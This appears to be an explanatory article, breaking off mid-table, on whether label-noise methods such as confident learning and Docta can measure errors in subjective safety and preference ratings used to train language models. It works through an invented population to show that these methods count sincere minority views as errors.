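# Estimating label noise in subjective human ratings without ground truth

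## What it means for a subjective rating to be wrong

Companies and researchers who build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, pay people called raters to label, score or compare the models' responses. A rater might judge whether a response is safe, or which of two responses is better. Developers use these ratings to train and test their models, so wrong ratings can make a model worse or give a false picture of how safe it is. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have methods that use only the data to estimate how many labels in a dataset are wrong and to identify the suspect ones. These methods make sense for questions with a correct answer, such as which digit an image shows. Whether they also work for questions on which thoughtful people disagree depends on what it means for a rating to be wrong in those cases.

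### How raters produce the data

A safety rating is a judgment about one response. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical example, in which a user whose company faces a government lawsuit asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. A response that recommends sending the money through an intermediary is labeled "unsafe", while one that warns that bribery is illegal and recommends a lawyer is labeled "safe". Twenty-eight full-time raters worked on labels like these with help from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, which proposed a label and an analysis for the rater to consider.

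In other projects, raters answer narrower questions and their answers are combined. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, showed raters conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The raters answered "No", "Yes" or "Unsure" to questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy violations. A single "Yes" counted as a reason to call the conversation unsafe.

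A preference pair is two responses to one prompt and a record of which one the rater preferred. In the bribery case, the raters judged the warning both more helpful and less harmful than the advice. These two judgments can also favor different responses. When a user asked how to hack into a government database and both responses gave real help, the raters found one response more helpful and the other less harmful.

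In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had raters compare two candidate responses at every turn of a live conversation. Raters picked the more helpful and honest response or, when the task was to provoke the model, the more harmful one. They could also indicate the strength of their preference. The researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so each remaining pair records which response the rater chose but not how strongly they preferred it.

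*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of such judgements in training data, in the reward signal during training, and in evaluations. Preference pairs are usually used to train a reward model, which learns from human ratings or preferences to score responses. In the version that Ji and colleagues use, the probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 is $1/(1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)})$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two scores. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices, and the language model then learns to write responses that score well. If a pair is recorded the wrong way round, it pushes the scores in the wrong direction.

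### Label noise without an answer key

Label noise means recorded labels that differ from the ones the rater should have recorded, and the noise rate is the share of a dataset's labels that are wrong. Both are easy to measure with an answer key. For example, if someone checks 1,000 labelled images of digits and finds 30 mistakes, the noise rate is 3%. When nobody can check every label, the answer key for a sample can be a gold standard, which is a set of labels trusted as correct.

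Without any key, a noise model has to assume one. It posits a latent label for each item, an unobserved "true" label that the recorded label may or may not match. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow the simplest form from survey research:

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \varepsilon_{ijt}$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the true label of item $j$, $Y_{ijt}$ is the label that rater $i$ gives it on occasion $t$, and $\varepsilon_{ijt}$ is the error. The model splits the error into the difficulty of the item, the stable habits of the rater and passing lapses such as fatigue. Because $\mu_j$ depends only on the item and not on the rater, any departure from it is an error by definition.

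Latent-label models assume that every item has one correct label. That is a safe assumption for a handwritten 7, but for an insult it rules out in advance that raters who disagree could both be right. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* that a comment may have no correct toxicity label, and that the share of raters who call it toxic may be what matters. A latent-label model will still assign the comment a label and count every rater who chose a different one as mistaken.

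Using experts does not reliably fix this. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of safety testing for mental-health AI, traces disagreement among expert evaluators to differing frameworks and norms. An expert's label may therefore be better informed than other labels, but it is still an opinion.

In Bai and colleagues' study, the researchers and the raters chose the same response in only about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons, where coin-flipping would have given 50%. The other 37% must include both mistakes, by researchers or raters, and differences of opinion. The researchers had deliberately left "helpful" and "harmful" undefined and let raters follow their own intuitions, so the researchers' choices can't be treated as the correct answers. We therefore can't tell from the agreement rate alone how many of the disagreements were mistakes.

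### Three targets for one rating

Much of the confusion clears once someone says what the rating is supposed to match. There are at least three candidates.

A rating can be wrong by the standard of the rater's own considered view, which is the answer they would give after reading carefully and thinking it over. Chew and colleagues allow for this by giving each rater their own true rating, $\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij}$, where $\delta_{ij}$ is the stable difference between how rater $i$ reads the item and how people in general read it. In one of their examples, two raters see the remark "You're being ridiculous"; one calls it offensive every time and the other never does. Each stands by their answer on review, so neither is wrong. In another example, "Whatever you say, boss", both raters hold that sarcasm is offensive, but one keeps missing the sarcasm and so is consistently wrong by their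 own standard. Zhang and colleagues point out that a rater who answers differently after a long interval may simply have changed their mind.

A rating can also be meant to estimate a population's view. Zhang and colleagues describe a gap between the probability that a rater with limited time and attention finds a comment toxic and the probability that an average reader would. The population has to be specified, because groups can disagree. In the DICES data, Oesterling and colleagues found that raters with a college education labelled a chatbot response suggesting tea for a cough unsafe, while raters with a high-school education or less labelled it safe. Whether an "unsafe" rating of that response is wrong therefore depends on which group's view it is meant to estimate. Projects commonly collect several ratings per item and keep the majority's answer, which makes a population's view the target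 even if they didn't intend it.

The remaining option is to call a rating wrong when it misapplies written guidelines. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call this approach prescriptive, because the guidelines set one belief in advance and raters encode it. In the descriptive approach, raters report their own beliefs. Ji and colleagues use prescriptive guidelines, under which a safe response to a dangerous question counts as safe, and a list of swear words counts as unsafe even when the user asked for one.

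Under that last rule, a rating can be right in one sense and wrong in another. Suppose a rater who sees no harm in swearing reads the list and marks it "safe". The rating accurately reports the rater's considered view but is wrong under the guidelines. It matches the majority view in the rater's country if 70% of adults there would call the list safe, but not if only 30% would.

Guidelines are the closest thing to an answer key for subjective ratings, but they don't cover every case. Experts labeled one DICES conversation "safe", while some raters marked it unsafe because the chatbot changed the subject when it could have refused or corrected the user. Oesterling and colleagues conclude that the policy does not settle the question and that the raters' objection is reasonable. Ji and colleagues told their raters to set aside questions that depend purely on personal taste. On the remaining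 cases, raters agreed with the researchers 83.8% of the time, and even project managers did so only 88.2% of the time.

Which target is appropriate depends on what the data are for. A company that enforces a content policy needs the guidelines applied, while a survey of opinion needs the raters' own views. Röttger and colleagues advise dataset makers to pick one approach and document it. Public datasets vary a good deal on this:

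- HH-RLHF, the dataset of Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, has about 160,000 preference pairs based on raters' own ideas of helpfulness and harm, and *Suan* (2026), a method for safety training, still draws on 50,000 of them.
- PKU-SafeRLHF has safety labels for 265,000 question-and-answer pairs, along with 166,800 preference records, all made under written guidelines.
- HelpSteer, from Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, has about 37,000 responses that raters scored from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, with guidelines for each score.
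- SHP, which Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta introduced in 2022, takes its preferences from conversations on the discussion site Reddit.
- DICES includes a set of 350 conversations, each with ratings from the same 123 people in the United States and a gold-standard label from a safety expert.
- PRISM, from Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, records how 1,500 people from 75 countries scored chatbot responses, many of them on controversial topics, with no guidelines on what a good response is.
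- PluriHarms, from Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, has 150 prompts that 100 people each scored from 0 to 100 for harmfulness, according to their own values.

### Rating error and human label variation

Two raters can give different labels because one of them slipped or because they see the matter differently. In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked raters for their reasons and distinguished error from variation by whether those reasons were valid. A rating error is a label given for an invalid reason, such as a slip, a misread instruction or careless clicking. Human label variation occurs when people give the same item different labels for valid reasons. The term "human label variation" comes from Plank (2022), who objected in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* to treating all such variation as noise.

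The definition depends on why the rater chose a label, so the rate of rating error and the noise rate are different quantities. Someone who clicks at random on a safe-or-unsafe question will pick the label they would have chosen anyway about half the time. Every random click is a rating error, but only about half of them put a wrong label in the data. Conversely, the rater who tolerates swearing commits no rating error when asked for a personal opinion, but anyone who later compares the label with the guidelines will count it as noise.

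Real datasets contain both. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 raters for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Oesterling and colleagues examined the same dataset and found raters who had judged the whole conversation instead of just the chatbot's response, so they marked good responses unsafe because the user had been abusive. Those ratings are errors because the raters misunderstood the task, but in the data they look the same as "unsafe" ratings from strict, careful raters.

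Raters for *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on reasoning about toxic comments, reviewed their disagreements and classified them. Depending on the question, they had originally given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments. After they corrected errors and accepted some differing answers as equally correct, agreement reached at least 72% on every question. They attributed most of the remaining disagreements to subjective interpretation. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) makes a similar distinction between error and subjective disagreement. It discards preference records that contradict themselves but keeps a pair that one rater labels "good, normal" and another "good, bad". This filter is safe, but it catches only errors that produce a contradiction, so it would miss a slip on a single safe-or-unsafe rating.

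### A population in which nobody errs

A hypothetical company has 1,000 responses and collects one rating for each, "safe" or "unsafe", from a randomly chosen member of the public. Half the responses are of kind A, such as blunt advice about recreational drugs, and 80% of people would judge any one of them unsafe. The other half are of kind B, such as crude jokes, and 10% of people would judge any one of them unsafe. The text of a response shows which kind it is, and nothing else in the text affects how people rate it. Every rater reads carefully, understands the question and answers sincerely, so the rate of rating error is zero.

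| | Responses | Share of people who say "unsafe" | Ratings of "unsafe" | Ratings of "safe" | Ratings against the majority view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind A | 500 | 80% | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| Kind B | 500 | 10% | 50 | 450 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 450 | 550 | 150 |

These are expected counts; a real draw would typically miss each of them by ten or so.

The noise rate of the same 1,000 ratings depends on the standard used to judge them. None of the ratings is wrong by the raters' own considered views, but 150 are wrong by the majority view of the population, a noise rate of 15%. The same 150 are wrong under guidelines that class kind A as unsafe and kind B as safe. If stricter guidelines class both kinds as unsafe, the 100 "safe" ratings of kind A and the 450 "safe" ratings of kind B are wrong, and the noise rate is 55%.

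A very different population could produce the same table if everyone agreed that kind A is unsafe and kind B is safe, but raters hit the wrong button on 20% of the kind A responses and 10% of the kind B responses. All 150 minority ratings would then be errors, and the company would be right to want them removed from its data. In the population where nobody errs, removing them would delete only the sincere views of the minority.

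Methods for estimating label noise take data like this and return an error rate or a set of labels flagged as suspect. For the careful and sincere raters in the invented population, the correct rate of rating error is zero, and no labels should be flagged. Which methods would give that result?

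## Confident learning: flagging labels that a model confidently contradicts

Confident learning is the best-known method of this sort, and *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) calls it a staple of the field. If a model trained on the labels gives a response a high probability of being "unsafe" and the recorded label is "safe", the label may be a mistake. In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) turned this idea into a procedure for counting and finding errors, which they released as Cleanlab, an open-source Python package. People have since run Cleanlab on preference data as well. The method needs only one label per item and no information about who gave it, so the hypothetical company could run it on its 1,000 responses as they are. A related method, CROWDLAB, combines several ratings.

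### From predicted probabilities to a noise rate

Confident learning starts from predicted probabilities, which must come from a model that was not trained on the label being checked, because a model can memorize a wrong label and reproduce it. Cross-validation ensures this. Northcutt and colleagues split the data into four parts, trained a model on three, predicted the labels of the fourth, and rotated the parts until every item had a prediction. Any classifier that outputs probabilities works.

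Write $\hat p_j(x)$ for the predicted probability that item $x$ carries label $j$, and $X_j$ for the set of items whose recorded label is $j$. Each label gets its own threshold, which is the average predicted probability of that label among the items that carry it:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} \hat p_j(x)$$

The thresholds correct for a model that favors some labels over others. If a model gives "unsafe" a high probability for every response, the average for "unsafe" is also high, so a response needs a higher probability to count as unsafe.

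Each item now gets a suspected label, which is the label whose predicted probability reaches its threshold. If several labels reach their thresholds, the one with the highest probability wins. If none does, the item drops out of the count. The method then builds a table of recorded labels against suspected labels, where the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the number of items with recorded label $i$ and suspected label $j$:

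$$C_{ij} = \Big|\Big\{x \in X_i : j = \arg\max_{l\,:\,\hat p_l(x) \ge t_l} \hat p_l(x)\Big\}\Big|$$

MIT's *Label Errors* (2024), a lecture from a course on data quality, gives an example with eight images of animals. Two are labeled "cow", four "fox" and two "dog", and the probability thresholds for these classes are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9. For five images, the suspected label matches the recorded one. One image labeled "cow" meets the threshold for "fox", and one labeled "fox" meets the threshold for "cow". The remaining image is labeled "dog", but its predicted probability of being a dog is only 0.5, so it is left out.

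Because of dropouts like this, the counts need calibrating. There are two recorded dogs and only one in the table. Calibration scales each row so that it adds up to the number of items with that recorded label, then divides by the total number of items $n$:

$$\hat Q_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{C_{ij}}{\sum_k C_{ik}}\cdot |X_i|$$

The result is an estimate of the joint distribution of recorded and latent labels, that is, of how often each combination of the two occurs. The noise rate is whatever lies off the diagonal:

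$$\hat\rho = 1 - \sum_i \hat Q_{ii}$$

In the animal example, the dog row doubles, the table's entries sum to eight, and the two mismatched images give a noise rate of 25%. Dividing each column of $\hat Q$ by its sum gives the transition matrix, which contains the probability of each recorded label given an item's latent class.

A noise rate says how many labels are wrong but not which ones. Northcutt and colleagues tested five rules for choosing the labels to flag:

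- Flag every item whose most probable label differs from the recorded one. This is a baseline that ignores the thresholds.
- Flag every item that falls off the diagonal of the count table. This is their default.
- For each recorded label, take the estimated number of errors from $\hat Q$ and flag that many items, starting with those where the recorded label has the lowest predicted probability.
- For each pair of recorded label $i$ and suspected label $j$, flag the estimated number of items, starting with the largest gap $\hat p_j(x) - \hat p_i(x)$.
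- Flag only the items that the previous two rules both pick.

The user can then delete the flagged items and retrain the model, or have someone review them, starting with the largest gap.

### What the guarantee requires

Northcutt and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the flags include every error and nothing else. They assume that every item has one latent label $y^*$, and that a random process then turns some of these labels into different recorded labels $\tilde y$. They also assume that this noise is class-conditional, so its probability depends on the latent class and not on the particular item:

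$$p(\tilde y = i \mid y^* = j, x) = p(\tilde y = i \mid y^* = j)$$

The MIT lecture illustrates this with an example in which many photographs of boars are labeled "pig" but no photographs of missiles are. Under class-conditional noise, a clear photograph of a boar is as likely to be labeled "pig" as a blurry one.

If a model gives a response a 60% probability of being unsafe, the labels on similar responses may be split, or the model may be bad at judging that response. The lecture points out that telling these apart requires an assumption about how the noise arises.

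The simplest version of the theorem also assumes ideal predictions, meaning that the predicted probabilities equal the true rates at which items of each latent class receive each label. Those rates must meet two conditions for every class. Truly unsafe items, for example, must receive the label "unsafe" more often than any other label, and must receive it at a higher rate than items of other classes do.

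Northcutt and colleagues relax the assumption of an ideal model. The result still holds if a model inflates or shrinks its probabilities for a whole class, because the threshold for that class moves with them. Individual predictions can also be off, provided they stay on the right side of the threshold. If the ideal probability is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.6, the prediction can fall by a third without changing the item's place in the table. These stronger versions require that no item reaches two thresholds at once. They also drop the condition that a class's own label be its most common one, which matters for subjective ratings.

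In a later paper, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describe two ways in which the method fails. Take an item whose latent label is $j$:

- If $\hat p_j(x) < t_j$, the model isn't confident enough in the latent label, and the item never enters the cell where it belongs. A wrong label can go unnoticed this way.
- If $\hat p_k(x) \ge t_k$ for some other label $k$, the item can end up in the column for $k$. If its recorded label was right, the method now flags it.

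Examples of false flags include a photograph that shows only part of an old sewing machine and a view of a runway from inside an airplane, labeled "airplane". Both pictures are unusual and the model predicts their labels poorly, so a better model would produce fewer false flags like these.

### How the method does when there are answers to check against

Northcutt and colleagues first tested confident learning on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after deliberately flipping some of the labels. With 20% of labels flipped, the default rule caught 86% to 88% of them, and 67% to 70% of its flags were correct. Deleting the flagged images and retraining raised an image classifier's accuracy from about 78% to 91%. These results are good, but the researchers had generated the noise in exactly the form the theory assumes.

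Mistakes made by people are harder to count, but confident learning gave usable estimates on two datasets with human labels. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) compares estimates with known noise rates on several versions of the CIFAR photographs. On CIFAR-100N, where people relabeled photographs in 100 classes, confident learning estimated a noise rate of 34.7%, and the true rate was 41.3%. On CIFAR-10H, which has human labels for the CIFAR-10 test photographs, it estimated 4.1%, and the true rate was 5.2%.

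Confident learning did much worse in a test on scanned documents. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports that a human review of 40,000 pages found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8% of them. Confident learning estimated the rate at 2.0% to 6.0%, depending on the model that supplied the probabilities, and its default settings found fewer than a quarter of the bad labels. The cruder baseline, which flags every page whose most probable category differs from its label, found 23.5% to 38.4% of them, but roughly half or more of its flags were false. Reports that quote a noise rate from confident learning should name the model used.

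The test people usually cite is a 2021 audit by Northcutt and colleagues, though most of the labels it covers have an objective answer. The researchers ran confident learning on ten popular datasets of images, text and audio. They then paid workers to check every flagged label in eight of the datasets and a random sample of the flagged labels in the two largest. Five workers saw each item and chose between the recorded label, the model's predicted label, both, or neither. If fewer than three of the five chose the recorded label, the researchers counted it as an error.

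By that standard, the average dataset had errors in 51% of its flagged labels and in at least 3.3% of all its labels. The workers confirmed only 15 of 100 flags on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but 275 of 307 on AudioSet, a set of sound clips.

In the audit, experts examined 1,934 photographs from ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes, and found errors in 41% of the flagged ones and 16% of the others. Flagged labels were more likely to be wrong, so it makes sense to review them first. But about 89% of the photographs had no flag, so the method missed most of the errors. The researchers concluded that nearly 20% of the ImageNet labels they studied were wrong, compared with their estimate of 6% from the flags alone.

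The audit's definition of an error matters more for subjective ratings, because the rule above also counts a flag as confirmed when the five workers reach no majority. This makes little difference for photographs of animals, but two of the datasets consist of reviews, which are closer to opinion. Of the 725 flagged IMDB movie reviews that counted as errors, 552 had no majority among the workers. The same was true of 430 of the 732 errors in a sample of Amazon reviews.

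An IMDB label records whether the reviewer gave the movie a high or a low score. If five strangers disagree about how a review reads, their disagreement is evidence about the writing, but only weak evidence that the reviewer chose the wrong score. The earlier paper shows the same problem in Amazon reviews. Someone gave an album one star and wrote, "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b." The model failed to detect the sarcasm, and confident learning flagged the rating and suggested a more favorable one.

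Even on ImageNet, many of the flagged labels were not mistakes. The largest group in the 2019 paper's table of counts was 645 images labeled "projectile" with the suspected label "missile". A missile is a projectile, so both labels are right. When the researchers checked 500 flagged images by hand, they found a problem with 58% of them, but that figure includes images with several valid labels and images from overlapping classes, as well as outright errors.

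### Do flags track human uncertainty?

Flagged labels are not always errors, but they may still mark the items people find hard to judge. Zhang and Evans (2021) tested this on CIFAR-10 in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*. They trained a classifier on the training photographs, used confident learning to flag labels among the 10,000 test photographs, and compared the flags with the human labels in CIFAR-10H.

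For each photograph they calculated a score for human uncertainty. If $\eta_c$ is the share of people who chose the recorded label and $\eta_{\text{other}}$ is the share who chose the most popular alternative, the score is

$$1 - \eta_c + \eta_{\text{other}}$$

The score is 0 when everyone chose the recorded label, 1 when another label was equally popular, and 2 when everyone chose the same other label.

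The flagged photographs had somewhat higher scores than the rest, but the correlation was weak. More than 30% of the flagged photographs had a score of exactly 0, which means every person had agreed with the label. Zhang and Evans then treated a score above 0.5 as real uncertainty and varied the number of flags. Fewer than a quarter of the flagged photographs scored above 0.5, no matter how many were flagged.

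Part of the reason is that people rarely disagree about these photographs. More than 80% of them had a score below 0.1, and any method that looks for something rare will produce many false alarms. Still, the second failure case, where everyone gives a photograph the same label and the model gets it wrong, seems to be common. This doesn't contradict the good estimate for CIFAR-10H in the 2026 comparison, which scored the method on whether it found wrong labels. A method can do that reasonably well and still be poor at identifying the items people disagree about.

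These false alarms come from the model, so what would happen with a model that made no mistakes?

### A perfect model on the invented population

In the earlier example, 80% of people judge a kind A response unsafe, 10% judge a kind B response unsafe, and nobody makes mistakes. Suppose the company trains a perfectly calibrated model on the ratings.

Calibration normally means that when a model gives a probability of 80%, it is correct 80% of the time, a definition that needs a correct label. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) discusses this problem and compares a model's confidence with a single label drawn at random from the labels people would give. By that standard, the perfect model, which predicts the ratings as well as any model could, gives every kind A response an 80% probability of "unsafe" and every kind B response 10%.

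The threshold for "unsafe" is the average predicted probability of "unsafe" among the 450 responses with that label, of which 400 are kind A and 50 are kind B. The threshold for "safe" works the same way:

$$t_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{400 \times 0.8 + 50 \times 0.1}{450} \approx 0.72 \qquad t_{\text{safe}} = \frac{100 \times 0.2 + 450 \times 0.9}{550} \approx 0.77$$

Every kind A response has a probability of 0.8 for "unsafe", which is above the threshold of 0.72, and only 0.2 for "safe". Its suspected label is "unsafe", whatever label its rater gave. Every kind B response has a probability of 0.9 for "safe", which is above the threshold of 0.77, so its suspected label is "safe".

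| Recorded label | Suspected "unsafe" | Suspected "safe" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unsafe" | 400 (kind A) | 50 (kind B) | 450 |
| "Safe" | 100 (kind A) | 450 (kind B) | 550 |

The rows already add up to the recorded totals, so calibration only divides each entry by 1,000. The off-diagonal entries are 0.05 and 0.10, so the estimated noise rate is 15%. All five rules flag the same 150 labels, and all 150 flags are false because nobody erred.

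Sorting the flags by the gap between the two probabilities also makes rarer sincere views look more suspect. The 50 people who object to crude jokes come first, with a gap of 0.8, followed by the 100 people who don't mind blunt advice about drugs, with a gap of 0.6.

If the company deletes the flagged ratings, 850 remain, with every kind A response labeled "unsafe" and every kind B response labeled "safe". Northcutt and colleagues recommend giving the remaining items extra weight to make up for the deletions, here 1.25 for "unsafe" and about 1.11 for "safe". This restores the balance between the two kinds but not the deleted views. A model trained on the cleaned data would learn that everyone considers kind A unsafe, when one person in five does not.

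### Which assumption failed

The model's predictions are ideal in the theorem's sense, so they are not the source of the problem this time. The rates also meet the theorem's conditions. Kind A responses receive "unsafe" 80% of the time, more often than they receive "safe" and more often than kind B responses receive "unsafe". The corresponding comparisons hold for kind B. No response reaches both thresholds. The assumption of class-conditional noise also appears to hold, since every response of the same kind has the same chance of receiving a minority rating.

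The assumption that each response has one latent label fails in this population. Confident learning takes the 80% of raters who say "unsafe" as evidence that a kind A response really is unsafe, so it has to treat the other 20% as errors, even though there is no fact about the response that they got wrong.

The assumption is true in the other population from the previous section, where the minority ratings are all slips. The company would have the same labels and predicted probabilities there, so confident learning would flag the same 150 ratings, this time correctly. More data of this kind wouldn't distinguish the two populations, because both would produce the same proportions. The rate of rating error is therefore not identifiable from the text and one label per response.

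Confident learning doesn't, in general, measure the share of ratings that go against the majority view. Its 15% estimate equals that share for this population, and a company might want that number, but the two can differ in other populations. Suppose 60% of people, instead of 10%, judged kind B unsafe. The thresholds would then be about 0.71 for "unsafe" and 0.33 for "safe". A kind B response would have a probability of 0.6 for "unsafe", which is below the threshold, and 0.4 for "safe", which is above it. Its suspected label would be "safe", and the default rule would flag the 300 "unsafe" ratings, although they are the majority. The estimated noise rate would be 40%, when only 30% of the ratings go against the majority.

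This follows from the method's design, which uses relative thresholds. A response counts as safe if it is safer than the typical response labeled safe. When there is a latent label, this lets the method recover a class whose labels are mostly wrong, which is why the stronger versions of the theorem don't need the condition about the most common label. When the labels are opinions, the method can flag an ordinary majority label as an error.

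The developers of these methods are fairly open about this limit. The MIT lecture sets aside items with more than one correct label. Its list of sources of label noise includes wrong clicks, mismeasurement and incompetence, but not differences of opinion. Its example of a mistaken toxicity label is a tweet welcoming someone to a team, which hardly anyone would call toxic.

Newer detectors find more errors but mostly keep the assumption. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, track how a model's predictions change during training. On CIFAR-100N, their method had an F1 score of 81%, compared with 68% for confident learning. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are correct. They say disagreement between raters is a different problem, outside the scope of their work.

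George, Nodet and colleagues (2024), in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, consider what "mislabeled" could mean when an item has a distribution of valid labels. They ask whether the rarer label would be a mistake if an item belongs to one class with probability 99% and to another with probability 1%. They pick a cutoff $\tau$ and call a label wrong if its true probability for that item is below $\tau$. They add that this may be a poor definition when the rare cases are the ones that matter, as in work on fairness.

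In the invented population, a cutoff of 0.05 gives a noise rate of zero, because even the rarest view has a probability of 0.1. A cutoff of 0.15 counts the 50 objections to crude jokes as mistakes, for a noise rate of 5%, and a cutoff of 0.25 counts all 150 minority ratings as mistakes. The company would have to decide how rare a view can be before it counts as a mistake. Confident learning calculates its thresholds from the ratings, so its user doesn't have to make that decision.

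## Estimating noise from disagreement between similar items

Confident learning needs a classifier trained on the suspect dataset, so wrong labels can distort the predictions it relies on. Comparing similar items doesn't require training one. If two responses are nearly identical but one is labeled "safe" and the other "unsafe", one of the labels is presumably wrong. In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) built an open-source tool, Docta, on this idea and ran it on data for training language models to be harmless. Like confident learning, Docta needs only one label per item, so the hypothetical company could run it too.

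### Three labels, three unknowns

Docta first uses a pretrained sentence encoder to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. For each item, it then finds the two nearest neighbors, the items with the most similar embeddings, and compares the three recorded labels.

The equations come from *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhu, Song and Liu, 2021). They assume that an item and its two nearest neighbors share a latent label, that the noise is class-conditional, and that errors are independent, so a wrong label on one item doesn't make a wrong label on its neighbor more likely.

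Let $p$ be the share of items whose latent label is "unsafe", $e_1$ the probability that such an item is recorded as "safe", and $e_2$ the probability that a latently safe item is recorded as "unsafe". The probabilities that one label, two neighboring labels and three neighboring labels all say "unsafe" are then:

$$c_1 = p(1-e_1) + (1-p)e_2$$
$$c_2 = p(1-e_1)^2 + (1-p)e_2^2$$
$$c_3 = p(1-e_1)^3 + (1-p)e_2^3$$

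With two classes, the equations for other combinations, such as "unsafe, safe, safe", follow from these three. The left-hand sides are frequencies counted from the data. Docta searches numerically for the values of $p$, $e_1$ and $e_2$ that best fit the counts, and the two error rates give the transition matrix.

Suppose the encoder separates the two kinds of response in the invented population perfectly, so every response has neighbors of its own kind. A single label is "unsafe" 45% of the time, two neighboring labels are both "unsafe" 32.5% of the time, and three are all "unsafe" 25.65% of the time. The solution is $p = 0.5$, $e_1 = 0.2$ and $e_2 = 0.1$. Docta would report that raters mislabel 20% of kind A and 10% of kind B, for a noise rate of 15%, even though no rater made a mistake.

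Pairs of neighbors wouldn't be enough to reach this answer, because the first two frequencies also fit a dataset in which 62% of responses are latently unsafe and raters miss 28% of those but never mislabel a safe one. Triples rule out that dataset, since only 23.5% of them would be all "unsafe" in it. Zhu, Song and Liu prove that triples always leave only one possible answer if the assumptions hold and the frequencies are exact. With two classes, their proof requires both error rates to be below 50%.

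The proof concerns latent labels, which the invented population doesn't have. We could instead treat each rater's sincere answer as the correct label for the response they saw. Then there are no errors, but neighbors often have different correct labels. Three kind A responses would all have the same correct label only 52% of the time ($0.8^3 + 0.2^3$), and three kind B responses 73% of the time. *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* (Zhu, Dong and Liu, 2021) allows for this in its definition of similar items, under which neighbors may differ because the true label is itself probabilistic. The three equations have no term for that, so they count all of the disagreement as error.

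The method can also count a majority as mistaken, as confident learning did when 60% of people judged kind B unsafe. Two solutions fit the frequencies in that case, and neither has both error rates below 50%. One counts those unsafe judgments as errors and gives a noise rate of 40%, the same as confident learning, while the other gives a noise rate of 60%.

### From the matrix to a score and a set of flags

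Docta condenses the transition matrix $T$ into a "credibility" score, which measures how far $T$ is from the identity matrix $I$, the matrix of a dataset without errors:

$$\Psi = 1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{2K}}\lVert T - I \rVert_F$$

$K$ is the number of classes, and the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between entries. For two classes the score simplifies to $1 - \sqrt{(e_1^2 + e_2^2)/2}$. It is 1 when there are no errors and 0 only when every label is reversed. Labels assigned by coin flip score 0.5, so a credibility of 50% means the labels carry no information. The invented population scores 84%.

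The matrix also determines how many labels to flag. By Bayes' rule, the share of items recorded as $j$ whose latent label $y$ really is $j$ is

$$P(y=j \mid \tilde y=j) = \frac{P(\tilde y=j \mid y=j)\,P(y=j)}{P(\tilde y=j)}$$

For the company's 450 "unsafe" ratings, this is $0.8 \times 0.5 / 0.45$, or 89%, which leaves 50 to flag. The same calculation leaves 100 of the 550 "safe" ratings to flag.

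Docta chooses which labels to flag using SimiFeat, a ranking method from Zhu, Dong and Liu's paper. SimiFeat scores each label by how well the labels of a larger set of neighbors support it. *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets* (2026) describes a version that uses ten neighbors. With two classes, this amounts to ranking items by the share of neighbors that carry the same label and flagging those with the lowest share. Docta would flag the same 150 labels as confident learning if it used enough neighbors, but with only ten, chance variation among them would misplace a few of the flags.

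Docta can also replace the flagged labels. If the company accepted all 150 changes and ran the tool again, every kind A response would be labeled "unsafe" and every kind B response "safe", and credibility would rise from 84% to 100%. A higher score after cleaning is weak evidence that the labels have become more accurate, because changing labels to match their neighbors raises the score whether or not the new labels are correct.

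### What Docta found in safety data

Zhu and colleagues ran Docta on 11 datasets. Seven came from Jigsaw Civil Comments, about two million online comments rated for different forms of toxicity, and the other four were conversations with an AI assistant. On average, Docta flagged 6.16% of labels. The rate ranged from 2.22% for obscenity in the comments to 15.11% for Anthropic's Harmless data. Without the Harmless data, the average would be 5.3%.

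The table compares the results for the conversations with those for the invented population. BeaverTails and SafeRLHF each have more than 300,000 entries, made up of prompts, responses and safety labels. Red-Team has about 40,000 conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers out of an assistant.

| Dataset | Safe items recorded "unsafe" | Unsafe items recorded "safe" | Credibility | Labels flagged |
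|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF | 12.5% | 10.7% | 88.4% | 4.46% |
| BeaverTails | 15.4% | 11.1% | 86.6% | 6.96% |
| Invented population | 10% | 20% | 84% | 15% |
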